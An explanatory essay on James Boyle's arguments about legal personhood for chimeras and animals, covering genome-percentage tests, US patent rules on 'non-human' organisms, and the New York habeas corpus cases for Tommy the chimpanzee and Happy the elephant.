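# James Boyle on Chimeras, Animals and Species Membership as a Basis for Rights

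## Boyle's question, and Vanna: can genetics decide who is a person?

A legal person is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights, such as the right to own property, make a contract or bring a lawsuit. The term does not mean the same as "human", since corporations are legal persons and the law long denied that status to enslaved people. Anything that is not a legal person is a thing, which people can buy, sell or destroy. The legal scholar James Boyle calls the boundary between persons and things "the line". He asks where it should run once there are creatures that are partly human, or machines that think.

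Boyle is the William Neal Reynolds Professor of Law at Duke University, where he founded the Center for the Study of the Public Domain. He is also a former chair of Creative Commons, which publishes the free copyright licences of that name.

In *Endowed by Their Creator?*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Boyle (2011) posed the question through two invented beings: Hal, an artificial intelligence, and Vanna, a creature made from human and roundworm DNA. Boyle (2024) recalls in *The Line*, the book that grew out of it, that most of the law professors and judges who read the essay politely called its arguments thought-provoking but clearly saw the subject as science fiction.

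Most arguments about who counts as a person are between two views. On the species-based view, a being is a person if it belongs to the human species. On the capacity-based view, it is a person if it has abilities such as self-awareness, language or planning, whatever its species. Boyle observes that most people use both views without noticing. When asked why a human has rights and a chicken has none, they point to what human minds can do. Yet nobody asks an individual human to pass a test of those abilities, and most people would be horrified by a proposal to strip a coma patient of personhood. American law has no general theory of personhood. Anyone legally recognised as a human being is presumed to be a person, without further inquiry. A newly made creature cannot rely on that presumption, so somebody has to argue that it meets some criterion for personhood.

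Boyle expects courts that lack guidance from the text of the Constitution to borrow standards from fields with scientific prestige, much as the Supreme Court in *Roe v. Wade* tied its rules on abortion to the stages of fetal development. Genetics looks like a promising source of a standard for personhood, because if personhood depends on species, a laboratory test can perhaps show who is human.

### A human body and a roundworm's nerves

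A transgenic organism carries genes from another species. In biology, a chimera is an organism made of cells with different embryonic origins. A sheep with some human cells in its liver is therefore a chimera, even if no single cell contains genes from both species. Boyle's 2011 essay uses "chimera" more loosely, for any creature with genetic material from two species. Vanna is a chimera in his sense, though "transgenic" probably fits her better under the stricter biological usage.

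In the story, Vanna is a new line of genetically engineered sex dolls. Her designers used human DNA to make her look like a blonde woman in her twenties, and took the rest, including her "consciousness", from the roundworm *C. elegans*. She has no brainstem. Her inventor, whom Boyle names F.N. Stein, boasts that she has effectively no mental states, unless wriggling when touched counts as one. Dr. Stein wants to patent her, and his lawyers call her a "non-human" organism throughout the application.

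The Moral Majority and the Nevada Sex Workers Association are both outraged and demand that the police step in, on grounds ranging from slavery to unfair competition. The biotechnology industry replies that regulation would ruin medical research, and that a resemblance to a human being is no scientific basis for anything. Dr. Stein's lawyers warn that if Vanna's patent is struck down, the hundreds of existing patents on animals with some human DNA must be too, including those on the "onco-mice" that researchers have engineered to develop human cancers.

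Boyle does not expect anyone to build Vanna, because genetic engineers "are not that stupid": nothing would bring on regulation faster. He does think that real research is heading towards creatures at least as hard to classify. He cites Chinese scientists who reported in 2003 that they had combined rabbit eggs with human skin cells to make embryos, and a press report of 2007 on sheep with 15% human cells, which Esmail Zanjani of the University of Nevada had bred as a possible source of organs for transplant. The essay opens with the Stanford biologist Irving Weissman, who was considering mice whose brains would consist entirely of human cells. Weissman proposed to watch the mice and to kill any that developed a human brain architecture. (Boyle later lists these mice among things already made, but the passage he quotes describes a plan.)

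Vanna is an unusually clear test case because her capacities give her no claim at all. If she is a person, or even just something that nobody may own, it must be because she is human in some sense, and the question is then what that sense is.

### What 70% human would mean

Dr. Stein bases his answer on genome overlap. He argues that Vanna's genome overlaps with the human genome by only 70%, compared with 99% for a chimpanzee, 85% for a mouse and 75% for a pumpkin. By this measure, Vanna, whose whole appearance comes from human DNA, is less human than a pumpkin, which suggests that genome overlap is the wrong test.

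Boyle thinks such figures leave out more than they show, and he quotes at length from a fact sheet on comparative genomics to explain why. One gene can yield several different proteins, depending on how the cell cuts and rejoins the gene's RNA. A gene can also produce more or less protein at different times and in different cells. And since genes and proteins act on one another, slight changes in each of some 25,000 genes add up to a very different animal. The familiar claim that humans share 98% of their genes with apes is also imprecise, because the figure describes only how similar the related genes are, and quite a few genes probably have no counterpart in the other species.

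The philosopher Monika Piotrowska makes this objection more precise. In *What Does It Mean to Be 75% Pumpkin?* (2009), she argues that comparative genomics conflates two meanings of "gene". A functional gene is a unit that drives what cells, and ultimately whole organisms, do. A structural gene is a stretch of DNA identified by its make-up, whatever it does. Genomicists draw conclusions about how alike two organisms are because they believe they are comparing functional genes, but Piotrowska argues that their studies actually count structural genes. Two organisms may share a stretch of DNA and use it differently. Many of the conclusions that people draw from the percentages are therefore, in her words, "largely unwarranted, if not completely mistaken".

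The data behind the figures also had gaps. According to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, a 2025 paper, the ape reference genomes scientists had been using left some of the fastest-changing regions unresolved, including regions with gene families found in only one lineage. Those are regions where one would look for what sets a species apart.

A defender of genetic tests might accept all this and propose a better measure that compares what genes do. Boyle has two further objections that no better measure would resolve. The smaller one, which he makes in passing, is that genes alone do not determine what a species is. Biologists and philosophers use more than twenty definitions of "species", some based on interbreeding and others on ancestry or form. All of them classify an ordinary human being the same way, but they may classify a creature with ancestors in two species differently, and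 a court could not work out from DNA which definition to use.

Boyle considers the moral objection by far the largest. He illustrates it with a remark by Brian Cunningham, a former general counsel of a biotechnology company. In 1996, Cunningham wrote that it was "difficult to know what to think about" the Patent Office's refusal to grant patents broad enough to cover human beings, and pointed out that patents on implanted medical devices had not raised the same concerns. Boyle finds the comment remarkably tone-deaf. He and Cunningham disagree about what matters, not about any fact of biology, and a table of similarities proves very little without a theory of which similarities matter and why.

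A court that looked only at genes associated with speech or intelligence would first have to decide that speech or intelligence is what makes a person. That is a capacity-based view, and the genes would be a poor stand-in for the capacity because, as Boyle notes, there is almost never a single gene for a single trait. Boyle concludes that the characteristics people look for reflect the attributes they already value.

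This argument seems right as far as it goes, and it is a strong objection to the hope that laboratory work will settle who is a person. It is a weaker objection to people who hold the species-based view on other grounds, such as those who think that rights belong to whoever has human parents, because they don't rely on genetic percentages. The argument doesn't favor the rival view either, since basing rights on mental abilities also requires a theory of why those abilities matter, and Boyle accepts that consequence.

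### The patent rule

The word "non-human" in Vanna's application comes from a real rule. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and in 1987 an appeals board of the US Patent and Trademark Office reasoned that a new kind of oyster could qualify too. According to the USPTO's *Patent Eligible Subject Matter* (2019), a chapter of the manual for its examiners, the office then announced in April 1987 that it would consider animals patentable if they were non-human and did not occur in nature. It would reject any claim that included a human being, because the Constitution prohibits property rights in human beings. The Washington Post (1998) traced this prohibition to the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. The notice, which Boyle quotes, also advised applicants to add the limitation "non-human" to avoid rejection, and Dr. Stein's lawyers have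 done so. The passage contains no test of what is human, and the satire lies in how much therefore depends on the word "non-human".

In 1997 Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, applied for a patent on part-human embryos and animals, working with Jeremy Rifkin, a well-known campaigner against biotechnology. Newman did not intend to make the creatures, and patent law did not require a prototype. He explained in Beliefnet's *The Peril and Promise of Mix and Match Biotech* (2005) that he wanted an invention that was new, feasible and possibly profitable but that would offend most people's sense of how to use the technology. His examples included a "humanzee", part human and part chimpanzee, and a "humouse". The aim was to alert the public to the need for regulation.

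On 1 April 1998 the commissioner of patents, Bruce Lehman, told the press that the Patent Office would never approve Newman's patent on a part-human hybrid, and denounced half-human "monsters". Dowie (2004), in *Gods and Monsters*, reports that this shocked legal scholars, since the law obliged the office to keep silent about an application until it had decided. BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999) records that the office rejected the application in June of that year, in part because the claims, on their broadest reading, included a human being. Newman persisted until 11 February 2005, when the office issued its final rejection on the grounds that the hybrid would be too closely related to a human, as Weiss (2005) reported in *U.S. Denies Patent for a Too-Human Hybrid*. The rejection partly achieved Newman's aim, because he opposed patents on living things and had wanted a precedent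 that would stop others from profiting from similar inventions.

Accounts differ on what the office had refused. Animal People's *Patent on hybrid human denied* (2005) describes a mixture of human cells with those of another primate. *USPTO Examining What It Means to Be "Human"* (2005) quotes the application's original claim, which covers an embryo of human cells and cells from a species that is *not* a primate. That claim would include the humouse but not the humanzee. If closeness to humans is the test, the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee should matter a good deal, but the office had no scale for measuring it. John Doll, its deputy commissioner, made much of Boyle's argument six years before Boyle did. He admitted that he did not think anyone knew "in terms of crude percentages" how to tell humans from nonhumans, and said that guidance from Congress or the courts would be very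 helpful.

On 16 September 2011, half a year after Boyle's essay appeared, Congress barred any patent on a claim "directed to or encompassing a human organism". The U.S. Code (2018) prints the provision as a note to the patent statute. Its legislative history includes a statement by Representative Dave Weldon that the measure would not affect existing patents on genes, stem cells and animals with human genes, and would affirm the refusal to patent human organisms, including embryos and fetuses. The USPTO therefore treats the statute as confirming its existing practice. Patents on onco-mice remain safe, which weakens the threat that Dr. Stein's lawyers made, and a human embryo cannot be patented. But Congress defined none of the terms, as *Patentability of "Designer" Genes* (2014) points out, so an examiner would still have to decide whether Vanna is a "human organism", and explain the decision,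 with no more guidance than before.

Even refusing a patent on Vanna would not make her a person. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep could not patent such clones, because Dolly was an exact genetic copy of another sheep. Nobody concluded that Dolly had rights or that she had no owner. Similarly, denying an inventor a monopoly on making Vannas would not settle whether he may keep one as property.

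### Tests that mix looks, tissue and mind

In a footnote, Boyle summarises three other legal scholars' proposals for deciding whether an entity is human enough. D. Scott Bennett (2006) would define constitutional personhood by higher cognitive ability together with a "significant percentage" of human tissue. Rachel Fishman (1989) would count as human any entity with *either* higher intellectual functions *or* human genetics. Ryan Hagglund (2008), writing about patents, proposes a sliding scale on which the more a chimera looks like a human, the fewer mental faculties it needs to count as one.

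Boyle does not apply these tests to Vanna, but they may give different results. She fails Bennett's because she has no mind. She probably passes Fishman's, if the human DNA that shapes her body amounts to "human genetics", though that phrase raises the difficulties about percentages again. She is at the far end of Hagglund's scale, with a perfect human appearance and no faculties, and the result depends on whether "fewer" can include none. The authors differ little about biology but disagree about what should count. Bennett will not count human material without a mind, Fishman will, and Hagglund gives weight to the human form itself, which the biotechnology companies in Boyle's story dismiss as unscientific.

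### Doing without personhood

Boyle considers several ways lawmakers could avoid the word "person" if every test for it leads back to a dispute about values. They could ban making Vanna without claiming that she has rights, on the ground that a society that made such creatures would gradually lose respect for human life. They could protect a created being with rules like those against animal cruelty, so that Hal's makers, for example, could not legally erase him even if he is not a person. Or they could forbid the whole line of research before it crosses a dangerous boundary.

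Boyle has some sympathy for the ban on Vanna, but he points out that it leaves the larger question unanswered while experiments keep producing hybrids with more and more human characteristics. He also sees an irony in banning beings partly because we do not know how to classify them, which he calls "the ultimate penalty for conceptual controversy". Some bioethicists have taken that uncertainty more seriously. In *Crossing Species Boundaries*, Robert and Baylis criticise earlier attempts to forbid such mixtures and do not try to prove them immoral, but they end by alluding to the moral confusion that new interspecies beings would cause about what we owe them. Boyle raises no separate objection to rules against cruelty, though his earlier comment about a chicken shows their limit. The law may restrain the chicken's owner, but the chicken itself can make no claim on the owner or the state.

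Created beings could also be given a status in between, as corporations were. American courts gave corporations some constitutional rights and withheld others, without ever clearly explaining why corporations were persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. Boyle compares such a status for created beings to civil unions, which carried many of the protections of marriage but not the name. He expects many people to find it just as unsatisfactory, since it would create second-class citizens. He still thinks muddling through in roughly this way is the most likely outcome, though he does not admire the precedent.

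When Boyle presented a draft to a group of distinguished jurists, several of them saw no hard question. They thought personhood was for people like us, and some would have limited it to living human beings born of a man and a woman. Others in the room mentioned corporations, human clones, and a future child with DNA from both partners in a gay couple, all of which that definition would exclude. The jurists wavered over these cases but remained unmoved by Hal and Vanna. Their view bases personhood on species without relying on genetics, so Boyle's argument against genetic percentages does not answer it. The counterexamples show only that the definition needs repair. A judge could accept the clone and the child as human by any reasonable standard, treat the corporation as a convenient fiction, and still deny Vanna personhood.

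Boyle replies that Americans are now ashamed of most of the times they narrowed legal personhood to exclude Black people and women. He doubts that anyone could hear a created being plead for recognition without fearing another such failure. Since science and logic cannot settle who counts as a person in constitutional law, he turns to the moral philosophers of the Scottish Enlightenment, who held that morality comes from an intuitive sympathy with the predicament of others. He asks for a sympathy that is "both generous and humble".

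The appeal suits Hal far better than Vanna, because only Hal can plead. In 2011 Boyle worried mainly about too little sympathy. By the time of *The Line* he also worried that misplaced sympathy might lead people to think a genetically engineered mouse is human because it carries a lot of human DNA. Vanna invites the same mistake more strongly than any mouse could, because her human face would move people even though she has only the nervous system of a worm.

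## Chimpanzees and elephants in court: the Nonhuman Rights Project cases

Chimpanzees and elephants don't look human, but they remember, solve problems and are aware of themselves. A capacity-based view should therefore treat them far more generously than Vanna, who looks human but has almost no mind. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, began suing for the release of individual animals, and American judges have had to rule on the animals' claims since then.

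The law treats animals as things by default. Boyle's example, which he repeats in an interview with Kalb (2024), *Q&A with James Boyle*, is a chicken, whose owner may "sell it, eat it or dress it in Napoleonic finery". Wise wanted a court to recognize at least one animal as a legal person, rather than set better rules for owners.

### Why habeas corpus, and why New York

Habeas corpus is a court procedure for challenging unlawful detention. New York offers it to any illegally restrained "person", so a judge who granted it to a chimpanzee would have to accept that the chimpanzee was a person for at least that purpose. The procedure also had practical advantages for the group. Anyone may file on a detainee's behalf, so the group avoided the usual difficulty of showing that it had a right to sue. Courts can direct the writ (the court's order) at private captors as well as the state. New York's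 statute does not define "person", because the legislature left the scope of the writ to judges, who had widened it case by case.

The common law, which judges make, suited the group better than a statute. A judge interpreting a statute asks what the legislature meant by "person", and no legislature had chimpanzees in mind. Under the common law, Wise could argue that judges themselves had classed animals as things and had a duty to revise that classification as science and morals changed. According to Famous Trials' *Animal Rights on Trial (2013-2022)*, the group reviewed the law of various states and chose New York because its judges might be more open than most to that argument. It started with chimpanzees because they are genetically so close to humans, and because people in New York were keeping several of them.

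The Nonhuman Rights Project began its argument with affidavits from experts, among them the primatologist Jane Goodall, about what chimpanzees can do. Chimpanzees recognise their reflections, make tools, and take food when a competitor cannot see it. Stronger chimpanzees inspect a road and then guard weaker ones as they cross. The group argued that such behaviour shows autonomy, which its elephant experts later defined as directing one's behaviour by an internal cognitive process rather than by reflex.

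The lawyers made two arguments that a chimpanzee's autonomy entitles it to liberty. The argument from liberty was that the law protects people from confinement because they can choose how to live, and that a chimpanzee can choose too. The argument from equality was that if two beings are alike in the respect that justifies a right, the law should not give that right to only one of them. The group asked only for bodily liberty, not for chimpanzees to vote or own land. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Petition for Habeas Corpus* also contends that the New York statute that lets people set up trusts for the care of their animals had already made the animals it covers persons.

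The judges rarely disputed the science. They disputed whether autonomy gives anyone a right, and no affidavit from a primatologist could settle that.

### Tommy, Kiko and the duties test

In December 2013 the group filed petitions on behalf of four chimpanzees: Tommy in Gloversville, Kiko in Niagara Falls, and Hercules and Leo, whom Stony Brook University was using for research. Three trial judges refused even to make the owners justify the confinement.

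Tommy's appeal produced the most influential ruling. On 4 December 2014, Peters wrote for all five judges of the Appellate Division's Third Department, one of New York's intermediate appeal courts, in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014). The group's lawyer had conceded that Tommy's owners were breaking no law on keeping wild animals, so the case depended entirely on his legal status. Peters accepted that the lack of precedent was not decisive, since the writ is flexible, but she refused it because, in her view, rights come with duties. Under social contract theory, society grants rights to its members in exchange for their express or implied agreement to accept responsibilities. Legal dictionaries likewise define a person as a bearer of rights and duties. Corporations meet this definition because they can owe debts and answer for wrongs, but chimpanzees do not,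 because nobody can hold them legally accountable.

The obvious reply is that babies cannot bear duties either, nor can people in comas or with advanced dementia. Peters anticipated this in a footnote, writing that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to do so. She added that nothing in her decision limited any human's rights.

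The footnote changes the test considerably, because it lets a baby pass on the basis of what other humans can do, while Tommy still fails because of what chimpanzees cannot do. Boyle noticed the same habit in ordinary talk about personhood. There is a serious practical reason for it, since a rule that covers every human being protects the weakest from officials who might otherwise test them. That reason supports including all humans, but it gives no grounds for excluding a chimpanzee.

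Kiko's case failed in another department in 2015. The case of Hercules and Leo got further than any of the others. That year a judge in Manhattan ordered Stony Brook to appear and defend their detention, but after hearing argument she considered herself bound by Peters's ruling. The Nonhuman Rights Project maintains that this was the only reason she did not decide whether the chimpanzees were persons.

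The group then filed again for Tommy and Kiko, and took both cases to the First Department, in Manhattan. According to Boston University, the judges at the hearing pressed Wise for an example of "person" having meant a nonhuman. He mentioned partnerships and ships, but conceded that he had no case about a chimpanzee. He told the judges that asking for the rights of a person "does not mean declaring them a human being".

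All five judges ruled against him in the New York Appellate Division's *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Patrick C. Lavery* (2017). They thought the repeat petitions contained nothing new, which was enough to decide the case, but they also addressed the merits. They adopted the duties test and observed that nobody had suggested a chimpanzee charged with a crime would be fit to stand trial. This is an odd example, since a human defendant who is unfit for trial is still a person. Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who had filed a brief, pointed to the medieval courts that tried animals for attacking people and eating crops. The judges replied that none of those trials was modern or took place in New York.

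The judges dealt briefly with the argument about babies and comatose patients, writing that it "ignores the fact that these are still human beings, members of the human community". Peters had at least given a reason for judging humans as a group, but these judges relied on species membership alone. That makes the duties test almost unnecessary, because a human who fails it is still a person, and an animal that passed it would presumably still be rejected for not being human.

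### Judge Fahey's second thoughts

On 8 May 2018, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear the Nonhuman Rights Project's appeal. Five judges agreed and two took no part. One of the five, Eugene Fahey, wrote a concurring opinion that helped the Project more than anything else in the litigation.

Fahey (2018), in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Patrick C. Lavery*, agreed with the outcome because of the repeat petitions, but stressed that the refusal did not decide the merits. He then rejected the duties test, arguing that no one thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant child or a parent with dementia. He borrowed the philosopher Tom Regan's distinction between moral agents, who can choose to act as morality requires, and moral patients, who can be wronged whether or not they are agents. Without the duties test, Fahey concluded, the lower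 court's decision rested only on the premise that a chimpanzee is not human.

Fahey preferred to ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, without first deciding whether it fits the definition of a person. He thought the answer depends on the "intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species", so he too judged partly by species, but he considered what its members are like rather than whether they are human. He mentioned that chimpanzees share at least 96% of their DNA with humans. All of Boyle's and Piotrowska's objections to genetic percentages apply to that figure, though Fahey hardly needed it, given the evidence he had about chimpanzee minds.

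Fahey wrote that he had struggled with whether the court had been right to turn the group away in 2015, though he did not say that Tommy should go free. He also wrote that although one might argue about whether a chimpanzee is a person, "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". American law has no settled category for a being that is neither a person nor a thing.

### Four conceptions of a person

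Fahey drew in part on a brief that a group of philosophers had submitted that February. According to Courthouse News, the brief cited John Locke and Immanuel Kant in support of the chimpanzees. Andrews, Comstock and colleagues later expanded it into a book. They identify four conceptions of personhood in the rulings on Tommy and Kiko, and argue that none can include every human and exclude every other animal without being arbitrary.

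The species conception is the familiar view that rights depend on species membership. The philosophers object that evolution is gradual and that biology supplies no human essence to base rights on. Even a sharp boundary would need a moral justification, a point very close to Boyle's complaint about counting genes.

Peters used the social contract conception. The philosophers reply that she misread the tradition. For Locke and other contract theorists, the people who make the contract are already persons with some rights. The contract makes them citizens, so failing to sign one cannot show that Tommy is not a person.

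On the community conception, a person is someone with a place in a web of social relationships. The First Department's phrase "members of the human community" suggests this view. But Tommy and Kiko lived among humans, who had taken charge of them and made them dependent, so they had some social relationships too. If "human community" means only the human species, the court has returned to the species conception.

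Under the capacities conception, personhood depends on abilities such as autonomy, self-awareness and emotion. The philosophers argue that autonomy is enough and that chimpanzees have it. They do not require all of these abilities, because many humans lack some of them.

The brief is most persuasive on the social contract, where it shows that the courts used the theory in a way its founders would not have recognised. It is less conclusive on species. Basing personhood on species does draw exactly the line the courts wanted, with every human inside and every animal outside, so the argument depends on whether that line is arbitrary. Someone who believes that humans owe other humans a special loyalty, as parents do their own children, will say it is not. The philosophers would answer that loyalty may justify doing more for one's own kind but not locking up everyone else. This seems the better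 argument, though no New York court has had to accept it.

### Happy

The group's next important client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo had put down two of her companions, one after injuries from a fight with other elephants and one after an illness. It housed her apart from Patty, the only other elephant left, because the two did not get on. The group wanted Happy moved to a sanctuary, but again alleged no breach of welfare law.

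In June 2022 the New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Happy the elephant. It was the highest American court that had yet considered such a claim. Writing for the majority in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and self-aware and deserve compassion, but held that this does not entitle them to habeas corpus. She reasoned that the writ protects humans "because they are humans", with liberty rights that the law recognises.

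DiFiore still mentioned duties, writing that personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to bear them and that animals can bear them "neither individually nor collectively". But she relied mainly on species. Over eight years the New York courts had moved from a test of capacity that made an exception for humans to a rule based mainly on being human. The later rule is more candid, but it lacks the support that the duties test was meant to give it.

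Her other reasons did not depend on a theory of personhood. She took the group's request for a transfer from one enclosure to a larger one as an admission that Happy had no right to be at liberty. Fahey had addressed the same point in 2018, noting that New York precedent allows a habeas petition for a move to a different kind of institution. A court that freed a baby from an unlawful guardian would not put the baby out on the street either.

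DiFiore's worry about the consequences of a ruling for Happy, which might extend to farm animals, guide dogs and pets, is harder to answer. She predicted an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" and a flood of petitions, with no standard for deciding which species qualify or when confinement is unjust. Judge Rowan Wilson, in dissent, proposed that courts weigh the value of keeping a particular animal confined against the value of releasing it. The majority did not consider that an intelligible standard. His test would give judges a great deal of discretion, although courts weigh competing interests in many other fields. Wilson and the other dissenter, Jenny Rivera, had joined in refusing to hear Tommy and Kiko's appeal four years earlier.

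### The comparison with slavery

The dissenters relied on old cases in which judges had used habeas corpus for enslaved people and for abused women and children. DiFiore called the step from those cases to an elephant an "odious comparison with concerning implications". The charge has force because racists long likened Black people to apes to justify enslaving them, and a lawsuit that compares a chimpanzee to a slave can seem to repeat the insult. The cases also differ in principle, because enslaved people were human beings from whom the law had withheld a status that was always theirs. Freeing them corrected that wrong, and a defender of the species-based view can fully approve of it without having to extend the same status to elephants.

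Wise's group explained in openDemocracy (2015) that it had modelled its first suits partly on *Somerset v. Steuart*, the London case of 1772. Slavers had kidnapped James Somerset from West Africa as a child, and Charles Steuart had bought him. Somerset escaped, but slave-catchers seized him again. His godparents asked Lord Mansfield, the most powerful judge in England, for a writ of habeas corpus, and Mansfield granted it.

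The reply to the charge is that the comparison concerns what judges did, not what the captives were like. Mansfield issued the writ for a man whom others claimed as property. If courts could free only the kinds of captives they had freed before, Somerset would have remained a captive. This is a good reply to the argument from precedent, which every New York ruling relied on to some degree, but it cannot show that an elephant deserves what Somerset deserved. Both dissenters acknowledged the analogy's troubling implications and used it anyway, presumably because the history of the writ is hard to tell without it.

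### Colorado and Michigan

Courts in other states have reached the same result as New York's. A Connecticut appeals court had already dismissed a similar elephant case in 2019, warning that it would have to "upend this state's legal system" to rule otherwise. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* describes the group's petition to the Colorado Supreme Court for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. In January 2025, all six participating justices ruled against the elephants. The court treated the case as a question about the word "person" in Colorado's habeas statute, and held that an elephant is not a person, however sophisticated its mind. The group had relied on the common law, hoping to avoid this kind of reading. In October 2025, the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees at a private zoo.

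These defeats show that American judges will not make this change by themselves. They are weaker evidence about who ought to be a person, because nearly all the courts also said that the legislature should decide the question, and a judge can believe that while agreeing with everything in the philosophers' brief.

### What Boyle takes from the animal cases

Boyle devotes a chapter of *The Line* to nonhuman animals, including the court battles over chimpanzees. Belyaeva (2026) reviews the book in *The line of demarcation of personhood* and reports that he sees the struggle over animals as a forerunner of future disputes over artificial intelligence and hybrids. He also shows how human exceptionalism has shifted as abilities once thought uniquely human turned up in other animals or became hard to interpret. In her account, he is in no hurry to erase the boundary, and he neither crudely favours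 humans nor rushes to treat all forms of life as equal.

Boyle finds that the case for animals combines empathy, scientific evidence about their minds and moral philosophy. The New York cases suggest how each fares before a judge. The science was the strongest part, but it changed little because the courts could accept all of it and still rule for the owners. Both sides could appeal to empathy. DiFiore expressed sympathy for elephants too, and sympathy can lead to better zoos as easily as to rights. The philosophy impressed Fahey but did not win his vote. Hannah Drayson, reviewing *The Line* for the journal *Leonardo*, notes Boyle's doubts about how useful moral philosophy is in these disputes, and the cases give those doubts some support.

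Belyaeva summarises Boyle's view as a mixed one, in which every living human being is a person regardless of ability, and beings of other species may also claim recognition if they have significant mental and moral capacities. On that view, a court could protect the baby without testing whether it can bear duties, and would still have to hear Happy's case, though she might lose. DiFiore's demand for a standard would remain, because someone must decide which capacities are significant enough.

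*The Persona of AI* (2025), an otherwise admiring review in Splice Today, criticises Boyle for keeping to American cases. Boyle defends the choice by saying that his book is about how American society will respond to new kinds of persons. The reviewer is unconvinced, thinks the animal chapter in particular would have benefited from foreign cases, and mentions a court in Buenos Aires that granted personhood to a great ape. The ape was Sandra, an orangutan, whose case Wright (2022) also describes in *The Elephant in the Courtroom*.

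Boyle's choice is reasonable for predicting American rulings. When Wise's group told the First Department in 2017 that New Zealand had made a river a legal person, the judges called this "certainly of no guidance" in New York. But foreign cases can help test predictions about what happens after an animal wins. DiFiore feared for agriculture, medical research and pet ownership if a single elephant won, yet Argentina still has cattle ranches after a court there recognised an orangutan as having rights. One ruling about one ape is limited evidence, but no American court has made a similar ruling.

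## Chimpy, the part-human chimpanzee: species membership against capacities

Chimpy, a creature Boyle invented for *The Line*, would require the New York judges to ask whether it was human, which they never had to ask about Tommy. It has both human and chimpanzee DNA, and its IQ is about 60 in the book and 65 in Boyle's interview with Kalb. It cannot speak, but it is fluent in sign language. Its fictional inventor, Dr. F.N. Stein, who also made Vanna, patents the Chimpys, breeds them for work and advertises them as biddable, tractable and "guaranteed not to form unions". A Chimpy cannot sue on its own behalf, so other people have to argue for it, as the Nonhuman Rights Project did for Tommy and Happy.

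Unlike Vanna, Chimpy has mental abilities that overlap with those of humans. Doctors associate an IQ of 60 with mild intellectual disability, and many people who score there hold jobs, marry and vote.

Dr. Stein maintains that a Chimpy is only "a very fancy ape". People already own, breed, train and genetically alter animals, and he says he has merely done it better. On a television program, someone confronts him with the Declaration of Independence, in which all men are "endowed by their Creator" with rights. He agrees that this is true of human beings, then points to some Chimpys on the set, who are obeying orders to "eat bananas, scratch and look cute". He says that he is their creator and "gave them no such rights".

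Boyle finds that answer unsatisfying. Making a being doesn't normally entitle the maker to decide its moral status, or parents could decide their children's. Dr. Stein would reply that children are human, but then his case depends entirely on species, and it doesn't matter that he created the Chimpys. His advertising also weakens his case, because it promotes the very capacities he disregards when he defends owning Chimpys on the basis of their species. Customers want a Chimpy because it understands instructions and can answer, and a guarantee that it won't join a union would be unnecessary for an ordinary ape.

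Nobody is close to making an animal like Chimpy. In 2025 Robert Darnell's laboratory at Rockefeller University reported on mice with the human variant of NOVA1, a gene that helps nerve cells process RNA. The variant differs from the mouse version by a single amino acid. It changed the pups' calls to their mothers and the males' calls to females, but they were still mouse calls. In the experiment nearest to Chimpy, German and Japanese researchers reported in 2020 that they had put a human gene for brain growth into marmosets, which are small monkeys. The fetuses developed a larger neocortex, and the researchers chose not to let any be born because they could not foresee the consequences. The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, updated in 2025, rule out placing an embryo of mixed human and animal cells in the uterus of a human or an ape. These are professional standards,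 not law, and they concern mixtures of cells, whereas Dr. Stein works with genes.

### Species: no test for humans

The great strength of the species-based view is that no human has to pass a test, so a newborn and a permanently comatose adult are both persons. That matters because, as Boyle said in a keynote speech, human beings have "a pretty bad history" with personhood (Rainie, 2025, *The Line We Are Compelled to Confront*).

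The view gives no clear answer for Chimpy, because Chimpy's species is what is in dispute. In his fifth chapter, Boyle examines five criteria of humanity, which Lee (2026) lists in *The Rise of Synthetic Entities and the Reconstruction of the Concept* as percentage, provenance, procreation, portrayal and potential. Percentages of DNA have the faults that Vanna's case exposed, and the other criteria may conflict. According to Lee, Boyle finds that ethicists concentrate on a creature's intellectual potential, while the public reacts more to how it looks (portrayal) and where its material came from (provenance). If so, ethicists should be more sympathetic to Chimpy than the public is, and less sympathetic to Vanna. In a review of *The Line*, Drayson adds that people often settle such conflicts by an intuition about what is natural, and that popular opinion may therefore matter more than ethicists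 expect.

Critics call the species-based view speciesism, a word modelled on "racism". Boyle makes this comparison in his introduction, which appears in The Public Domain's *Read An Excerpt From The Line*. He considers the claim that the law should extend personhood to artificial intelligence only if doing so benefits the human species. If "artificial intelligence" is replaced with "slaves" and "human species" with "white race", the claim becomes one that a slaveholder could have made.

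The substitution damages the position of anyone who thinks that only the interests of those already inside the line count. It does less damage to the position of someone who believes that being human gives a person rights and who doesn't weigh costs and benefits. Lee reads Boyle as condemning speciesism as no different from racism. That reading seems too strong, because in the introduction Boyle attributes the substitution to "clever moral philosophers lurking in the bushes", and his own position still gives humans a privileged place.

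A humanist has a good reply to the comparison with racism. Racists made false claims about the people they excluded, whereas the differences between a human and a chicken are real. British abolitionists of the 1780s also appealed to a shared species when they put a kneeling slave on their seal with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?", which The Public Domain quotes. Anyone who calls such appeals a prejudice has to explain why this one was right.

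But the reply is weakest for Chimpy. Racism would still have been wrong even if some of the claims about average abilities had been true, because an average doesn't justify enslaving an individual. The mental gap between humans and chickens is wide, but there may be none between Chimpy and some humans. The abolitionists' slogan also shows only that being human is enough for rights, not that it is necessary. *Rethinking Human Rights for a More Than Human World* makes this distinction in a chapter that argues for separating human rights from human supremacism and suggests that humans may also be better off for it.

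### Capacities: the newborn and the coma patient

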